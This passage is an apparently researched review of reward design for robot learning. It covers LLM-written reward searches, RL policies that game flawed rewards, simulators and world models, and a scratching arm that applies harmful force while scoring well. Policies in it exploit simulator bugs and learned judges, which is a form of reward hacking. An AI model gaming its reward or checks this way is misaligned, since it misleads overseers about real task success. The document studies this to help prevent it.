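Two systems from 2023 had a language model write the reward code. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 an instruction and a short Python description of the environment. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies performed about as well as or better than policies trained on expert-written rewards. A person could then watch a video of the policy and type a correction, such as "use the door handles" for a robot that pulls a cabinet door by its edge. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of corrections raised success from near zero to almost 100%. However, the researchers supplied the corrections themselves, and weaker first drafts of the code improved less.

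Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the feedback too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reran the method on Meta-World's button-pressing task, and one round went as follows:

1. The language model received the task description and the simulator's source code, without the benchmark's own reward, and wrote eight reward functions.
2. A program checked that the code ran. All eight passed.
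3. PPO trained one policy with each reward for a million steps. The best reward, A, produced a policy with 89% success, and the worst, H, produced one with 0%.
4. Eureka kept A and dropped the other seven.
5. The language model received a record of how A's terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training.
6. It used this record to revise A into a new reward, A′, for the next round.

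The record in step 5 is useful because a success rate does not show why a reward failed. If the reaching term rises while the pressing term stays at zero, for example, the arm is getting to the button without pressing it. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the task score, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

The original Eureka used GPT-4 to write 16 candidate rewards per round, with five rounds per search and five separate searches per task. Its rewards matched or beat those of the benchmarks' own designers on 24 of 29 tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka was at a disadvantage because the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, but it benefited from being able to try up to 400 rewards per task and choose among them by the score used in the final comparison.

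A reward that survives this selection doesn't have to work the way its code suggests. In one example that Ma and colleagues print, for a hand turning an object to a target angle, the revised code has a term called "angular velocity penalty". It applies above a speed of 0.5 and subtracts

0.2 × e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

The penalty is almost 0.2 just above the threshold but only 0.016 at a speed of 1, so it nearly disappears as the object spins faster. A person checking the code might notice this error, but a search based only on scores does not check for it.

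### Which parts of the search matter

By 2026 there were many successors to Eureka, each tested in its own way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October, introduced a benchmark called BIRD that runs them all in one program. It compared six methods:

| Method | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the reward with the best score and revises it |
| REvolve | Evolves several separate groups of rewards, changing and combining them |
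| RF-Agent | Explores a tree of earlier rewards, so it can return to an old branch |
| R* | Swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers |
| CARD | Revises one reward at a time, and can reject a reward before training if it scores stored failures above successes |
| RDA | Revises the reward that a vision-language model rates best from images of the policies |

Five of the methods can use the benchmark's measurements, but RDA (Reward Design Agent) does not receive them. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) designed RDA to catch policies that reach the goal without following the instructions.

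The comparison covered 21 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve did best overall and came second to RDA on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most rewards are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights.

The researchers also switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD. Most had no clear benefit on the nine test tasks. Four clearly helped:

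- keeping the policy from the moment in training when it earned the most of its own reward, instead of the final policy;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of the search.

The benefit of ranking by task success comes partly from how the results were scored. Six of the nine tasks came from Meta-World, where BIRD's score is the success rate, so the search was selecting by the same metric later used to evaluate it.

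This work produced two simple recipes, ERA-U and ERA-S. The researchers developed ERA-U by starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. It adds five things to RDA. The language model describes its design idea before writing code, the search keeps the version of each policy from its peak, the visual judge gives a continuous score twice, the judge sees numbers from the simulator as well as images, and an old reward stays in place until a new one beats it. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success test. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across the 21 tasks, and the order was the same when the researchers excluded every task used in development. They present the recipes as evidence that simple choices can perform well, and expect further search to find better ones.

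The searches did not succeed by rediscovering the benchmark designers' rewards. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reward, after removing differences due to potential-based shaping. Across four methods and ten Meta-World tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 cases and rose in ten. Being closer to the benchmark's reward did not predict a better policy either.

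### Two people watch the results

Two of the BIRD paper's authors then rated 257 clips of trained policies. They judged whether the policy had completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behavior looked, meaning how closely it matched what they expected. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmarks' scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
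|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (arm assisting a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two weak correlations seem to have different causes. On the assistive tasks, people rated the robot higher than the benchmark did, because the arm held a plausible pose and the camera often couldn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. The benchmark's score was probably based on better information, since the simulator could track contact. On the humanoid tasks, people gave much lower ratings than the benchmark, which rewards upright forward movement that neither rater regarded as walking, so the benchmark's formula is more likely to be at fault.

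The nine high-scoring humanoid policies described earlier, which all looked unnatural to the raters, came from this set of 67. Another hand-written policy, which only rocked in place, earned a comparable reward, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to reinforcement learning.

The most worrying policy is the itch-scratching one mentioned earlier, which pressed a patient's arm with over 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. It still scored well on the benchmark's reward, and someone who watched only the video could have missed the problem because force is hard to see.

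The study can't show how often searches produce such behaviour, because it is small and the researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores. Both raters knew the study's purpose. Their completion ratings agreed well (a correlation of 0.83), but only 24 clips had ratings from both, and their naturalness ratings agreed less (0.54, on 17 clips). The correlation for assistive tasks is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76. The nine humanoids and the scratching arm are still solid counterexamples, because a single high-scoring policy that injures a patient shows that a high score doesn't guarantee safety.

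### When the written reward teaches nothing

Language models also write rewards that fail in plainer ways. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examined tasks with several steps and a reward only at the end, mostly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In the DoorKey task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt had three kinds of fault:

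- **Reward flooding.** A small bonus on every step swamps the reward for finishing. One DoorKey reward gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Fifty steps earned 1 point, the most that MiniGrid gives for reaching the goal.
- **Misread interfaces.** The code confuses the numbers that stand for actions, or reads a variable that doesn't exist.
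- **Weak shaping.** The bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer.

The proposed remedy is to train the agent for 500 episodes, diagnose the fault and ask the language model for a corrected reward, up to three times. For example, if the average reward is above 0.5 but success is below 20%, the program sends the model a warning that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The table shows average success on DoorKey and on KeyCorridor, another key-and-door task.

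| Reward | DoorKey (8×8 grid) | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written in one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised after seeing scores | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised after seeing scores and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised after seeing scores, the list and a diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |

Most of the improvement over revising from scores alone came with the fixed list. The diagnosis added 10 and 16 points, but results varied so much between the ten runs that chance could explain both gains.

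A stricter test gave the model the list and a full description of the interface from the start. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between first attempts and revised rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Stronger models also wrote first rewards that needed less repair. Claude Opus 5's first rewards averaged 91% on DoorKey and 84% on KeyCorridor, and revision raised both to 99.9%. The interface errors disappeared once the model had the full description. Much of the benefit attributed to diagnosis in the method's name may therefore come from a good prompt.

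The diagnosis can also do harm. Two running and hopping tasks have no test of success, so the program always recorded zero success and warned of reward hacking. The language model responded by deleting useful terms. In two of the grid worlds, LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward.

### Searching harder for the wrong thing

Automated search looks good compared with writing rewards by hand. Many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study couldn't use four numbers to specify a simple task, and they tried about four rewards each. A search can try dozens and measure what a robot learns from each. On 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues reported average success rates of 90% with RDA's rewards and 87% with Eureka's, compared with 74% for the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards and 17% for success-only rewards.

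But the search selects whichever candidate reward produces the policy that scores highest on F, even if that policy exploits a flaw in F. Suppose one candidate in ten leads to such an exploit, which scores 0.95, while policies that do the task as intended never score above 0.9. A designer who tries one reward has a 10% chance of ending up with the exploit. The chance rises to 57% for a search that picks the best of eight independent candidates, and to over 98% with 40 candidates. If policies that do the task as intended scored higher than the exploit, extra candidates would instead make the search more likely to find one of them.

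For example, in a package-delivery task, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. The benchmark's success test requires only the delivery, and Eureka's search, which had no images to examine, produced a humanoid that threw the package. RDA's early policies also reached full success by leaning on the package with the torso, but scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction.

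RDA's visual judge detected the missing hand contact. The language model then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact readings, so the humanoid got no reward for progress unless both hands touched the package. After further revisions, the score for following instructions reached 0.68, and the humanoid still delivered the package. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on this score and Eureka 0.47, though RDA's task success was slightly lower. However, another vision-language model gave these scores, and the researchers wrote the instructions themselves because the benchmark had none.

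A visual judge used in place of F is also imperfect. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) used video feedback to search for rewards that produce particular gaits. When the task was to make a four-legged robot crawl sideways like a crab, a video model gave ROOT's policy 4.4 out of 5 and a policy trained with Text2Reward 2.7. A measure based on foot contacts reversed that ranking, with 48% for ROOT's policy and 65% for Text2Reward's. In comparisons across the study, people preferred ROOT's policies 51% to 63% of the time, and the lower figure is close to chance.

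Search can also remove protections that a designer would want. *DrEureka* (2024) notes that straining the motors often raises a robot's score in simulation, so selecting rewards by score favours those without safety terms. It therefore prompts the language model to include such terms, but the model still chooses their weights. A separate force limit enforced during training would be harder for the search to sacrifice for a higher score.

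The BIRD researchers expect stronger language models to widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or feedback. They didn't test this prediction, and the package task shows that better feedback can narrow the gap. The objection also applies to hand-written rewards, since people revise those until the score looks good too. Automated search therefore makes sense when F measures nearly everything that matters, as it may for pressing a button. For a robot that touches patients, the designer should keep at least one measure out of both training and search. Assistax has a separate reward for what patients prefer, and the policy that pressed with 3 kN scored poorly on it.

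## Simulator errors and the move to physical robots

A reward can measure the right thing and still produce a useless robot if the simulator lets the robot earn it in ways the real world doesn't. The best-measured case is PointGoal navigation, where the usual reward for progress and arrival was reasonable but the simulator was flawed.

### Sliding along walls

Habitat, a simulator by Savva and colleagues, lets robots slide along the walls they hit. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether results in Habitat predict results on a physical robot, and discovered how much this sliding mattered.

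Researchers set up cardboard obstacles in three arrangements in a 6.5 by 10 m room and loaded a 3D scan of each arrangement into the simulator. They then trained nine navigation policies in other simulated buildings for 500 million steps each, varying the sensors and the training settings. Each policy made 45 runs in the real room on a LoCoBot and 45 in the simulated copies. The physical runs took 40.5 hours.

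Kadian and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine policies' simulated and real scores, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line match. With sliding on, as in a public Habitat competition in 2019, the correlation for success rate was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

The policies had learned to take shortcuts in simulation by sliding around obstacles. This fails on a real LoCoBot, which stops when its bump sensors touch something. The metric also overstated the benefit of sliding, because Habitat measured each move as the straight line between the robot's positions before and after it. If a move slid the robot 20 cm around a bulge in a wall and left it 18 cm from where it started, Habitat added only 18 cm to the path length, as though the robot had driven through the wall. Some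 measured paths were therefore shorter than the shortest possible path.

The error was in the simulator's rule for what happens after a collision. The simulator reported the robot's position correctly throughout, and the robot reached its goal in the simulated room.

Kadian and colleagues then searched for test settings that would predict the real results better. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Sliding off and no random error gave the best match:

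| Test setting | Correlation for success | Correlation for SPL | Pairs of policies whose SPL order reversed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

Both rows use the same nine policies. The researchers chose the settings that best fitted these policies, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for new ones. With only nine policies, the 95% interval around 0.844 is also wide, running from about 0.4 to 0.97. But the improvement is unlikely to be luck, because real robots do stop at walls.

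The same change showed how much a policy could depend on sliding. In simulated Gibson buildings, a policy with a depth camera, trained with sliding, scored an SPL of 0.66 with sliding on and 0.35 with it off. A similar policy, trained without sliding and with some random error in its movements, fell only from 0.68 to 0.59.

Some recent simulators predict real results well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated picking results and results from 752 real picking tasks. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for success on general manipulation tasks and 0.74 over all its tasks. However, the policy in the *X2Real* comparison was trained on no simulated data, so it could not have learned the simulator's flaws. Kadian and colleagues' policies trained in simulation for 500 million steps, which gave them a chance to do so. A simulator that predicts real results well for policies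 trained elsewhere can therefore still be a bad place to train them.

A policy can also behave differently in simulation and on a real robot even when its scores are similar. When the *X2Real* policy had to put a spoon in a bowl, it succeeded in 80% of simulated attempts and 100% of real ones, but it did the task differently in the two settings.

### Riding on boxes

The hide-and-seek agents that ran away behind a piece of wall found further exploits after the researchers closed off the playground. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the hiders get +1 on each step when they are all out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Although this reward describes the game fairly, the seekers learned to climb a ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even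 when they were not on the ground, so an agent could stand on a box, grip it and move it, which is physically impossible.

Dharna and colleagues describe a different bug that the hiders found. When the hiders pushed ramps into a corner at a certain angle, an error in the physics engine let the ramps pass through the wall, so the seekers couldn't use them.

Box riding appeared after about 380 million episodes, about 270 million episodes after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps out of reach. Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies once the hiders could do this. Long training without an exploit is therefore poor evidence that a simulator has no exploitable errors.

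### Learning inside a predicted world

Programmers can patch a bug like box riding because someone wrote the faulty rule. This is harder when the simulator is a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens after each action.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play Doom inside a neural network that simulated the game, and the agent learned to stop the simulated monsters from firing. They first recorded 10,000 attempts by a random policy at a scene in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. From these recordings, the network learned to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. The agent's reward was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent also found movements that made fireballs vanish as they formed.

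Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how randomly the network chose among possible next images. They trained an agent at each setting and then tested it in the real game:

| Randomness setting | Steps survived in the world model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Agents with near-perfect scores in the world model did no better in the real game than a random policy, which survives 210 steps, so they had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the predicted monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to dodge. Raising the temperature made the predictions more random, which brought the fireballs back and made it harder for the agent to exploit precise errors in the model reliably. Too much randomness made the predicted game so hard that the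 agent learned less.

Training favours policies that the world model overrates, even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose 100 policies all succeed half the time in reality, and the model's predictions of their success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the highest predicted rate will be about 75%, or about 82% with 1,000 policies, although the chosen policy still succeeds only half the time.

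Hand-written simulators have this problem too, but a world model's errors also grow during use. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, give two reasons. The model bases each new stretch of video on frames it has already generated, so small errors build up. If each stretch has a 2% chance of going wrong, a sequence of 50 stretches has only a 36% chance of being entirely right. As the policy learns, its actions also drift away from those in the model's training data, leading to situations the model predicts badly.

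World models for robots also tend to predict success, because most of their training videos show robots succeeding. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the text prompt described a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean, realistic video of the robot lifting it.

Simply making the model more pessimistic doesn't solve this. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested counting every perturbed replay in the training data as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic, but it also gave lower values to actions that do work. The gap between its values for successful and failing actions was 0.10, compared with 0.28 for the paper's own method, CureWM. Even CureWM had no statistically established benefit when the robot used it to choose the best of several actions.

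### Videos that hide a failure

Reinforcement learning can also train the world model itself. The video model is then the policy, its output is a video of a robot doing a task, and a second model scores the video. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained video models this way with two general-purpose scorers and found four kinds of video that scored better than they deserved:

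| Fault in the video | Task it was meant to show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, shadow or an obstruction hides a physical defect | Two arms moving a red can and a silver can apart | 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality |
| The robot barely moves | An arm gripping a sofa cushion | 2.76 out of 5 for matching the instruction |
| The background loses its detail | An arm moving a green object towards a tray | 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality |
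| The motion breaks physical laws | Two arms opening a cardboard box | 3 out of 5 for physics |

These cases are weaker evidence of reward hacking than the sliding robots. Two of the scores are only middling, and the reward mostly stayed within a narrow range during training instead of climbing. The scores also partly reflected the problem. The video of the cans got only 0.35 for matching its instruction, and the video of the box got 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score.

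Adding separate scores together can still let good pictures make up for a failed task. Li, Lin and colleagues' own scoring formula shows why they needed an extra rule. With T for the task, P for physics and V for visual quality, the score is

(0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

A flawless-looking video of a robot failing has T = 0, P = 1 and V = 1, so it scores 0.30. A video of partial progress with major physical and visual defects has T = 0.45, P = 0.25 and V = 0.3, so it scores 0.25. The formula alone would therefore teach the model to produce good-looking videos of failed tasks. The extra rule sets the score to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed or the video doesn't show enough to judge.

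The scoring system first describes what happens in the video without access to the instruction, which makes it less likely to report the expected action instead of the actual one. It then checks the description against a fixed list of the task's requirements. On 60 videos that showed a failure or too little to judge, the system gave a positive score to 48 without the zero rule and to none with it. The two general-purpose scorers gave positive scores to all 60, although graded scorers rarely give exactly zero. An automatic process labeled the videos, and the researchers had used the same videos to develop the system, so it may do worse on new ones.

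A robot policy could later practise inside a video model trained this way. If the model had learned to blur failed grasps, it would give the policy false successes.

### Practising in an imperfect model

Training in a flawed world model can still improve a real robot. Jiang and colleagues limit the model's errors in three ways. The model keeps the first real camera image as an input throughout, so that the scene doesn't drift. Some imagined attempts start close to the decisive moment, such as just before a grasp, so the model has less video to predict. After a first round of training, they collect new attempts with the improved policy and use them to update the model. A small image classifier gives the reward for success.

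They then tested the resulting policies against policies from WMPO, an earlier method without these precautions, on two physical arms. Each figure is the average of three tasks with 30 trials each.

| Robot arm | Before reinforcement learning | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

Both methods did better than imitation alone, though the difference between them on the Piper could be due to chance.

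The length of training also matters. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that false predictions did less harm than one might expect, and that one policy learned a more stable grasp that worked on the real robot. With extended training, however, the policy could gradually learn to exploit the model's errors, so that success appeared to rise in the model while it fell on the robot. *DexWAC* (2026), which trains policies for robot hands, reports that average success rose from 65.5% to 67.75% after 500 updates, but warns that further training doesn't necessarily help. It says that errors are exploited especially strongly when a program picks the best of several proposed actions, which is to be expected because picking the highest-scoring option tends to favor those the model overrates.

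*HaWMPO* (2026) estimates how reliable each imagined attempt is and gives unreliable ones less influence on training. This improved results on LIBERO's simulated tasks, but the estimates rely on hand-designed signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss other errors. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether a policy can exploit a world model, because passive checks of the model's predictions can miss exploitable errors.

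### What randomising can repair

Engineers often use *domain randomisation* to protect a policy against simulator errors. They vary properties such as friction, lighting or motor error between episodes, so the policy can't depend on any one value.

Kadian and colleagues' results include a test of this. They trained policies without sliding at two levels of random movement error and then ran them on the real robot:

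| Sensor | Real SPL, half the standard error | Real SPL, full standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Colour camera | 0.33 | 0.44 |

More randomness in training helped with all three sensors. But the simulated test that best predicted the real results had no movement error, which suggests that the simulated errors didn't closely match the robot's. Random variation apparently doesn't have to be realistic to make a policy more robust.

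Randomisation can't fix an error that is the same in every version of the simulator. Suppose the proper route earns 8 points, while a shortcut that relies on sliding earns 10 where sliding works and 0 where it doesn't. The shortcut has the higher average if sliding works in more than 80% of versions. If the designer varies only the lighting, the furniture and the friction of the floor, sliding still works in all of them. To remove the incentive, the designer has to vary the collision rule, but a designer who already suspects that the rule is wrong can more simply correct it.

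The hide-and-seek agents learned to ride boxes even though Baker and colleagues randomised the rooms, the objects and the number of players. The randomisation never changed the rule that made riding possible. With less randomisation, fewer of the game's successive strategies appeared, so randomisation can also help agents become skilled enough to find a bug.

### Who decides success on a real robot

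Training on a physical robot removes the simulator's errors, but the reward must then come from people, sensors or a trained model. In *VLAW* (2026), each attempt gets a 1 for success or a 0 for failure when the robot is reset. The attempts, including failures, then help correct a world model. A fine-tuned vision-language model also judges success from video, and the researchers can adjust how cautious it is.

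A judge's false rewards do the most harm while the robot still fails often. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts, about 1% of its rewards are false. If it succeeds in 10%, as the Piper arm did when folding a towel before reinforcement learning, about 32% are false. Making the judge stricter reduces this share but also rejects some of the few true successes.

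People are slower judges, but the small physical trials with RoboReward suggest that they may be better ones.

### Why few physical hacks are on record

There are very few documented cases of a robot learning to hack its reward through trial and error on physical hardware. The closest examples fit only part of that description. The *PlayWorld* policies learned to exploit errors in a world model and then failed on a real robot. The policies that opened the wrong drawer on a real cabinet had learned to do so in simulation. The circuit that became a radio receiver evolved on physical hardware, but it wasn't a robot.

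One likely reason is that physical robots make few attempts. Each of Kadian and colleagues' physical runs took about six minutes. At that rate, the 380 million episodes that came before box riding appeared would take more than 4,000 years. Physical robots also often start from policies trained to imitate people, which makes strange behaviour less likely. A person usually watches the robot too. Safety rules required someone to monitor Kadian and colleagues' robot, and the researchers capped collisions at 40 per run to protect it. An engineer who is watching may notice a false reward and fix the sensor or classifier without publishing the incident.

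These reasons depend more on how people train robots today than on any protection the physical world provides. Automatic resets and learned judges would allow many more attempts with less supervision, which might make hacks more common.
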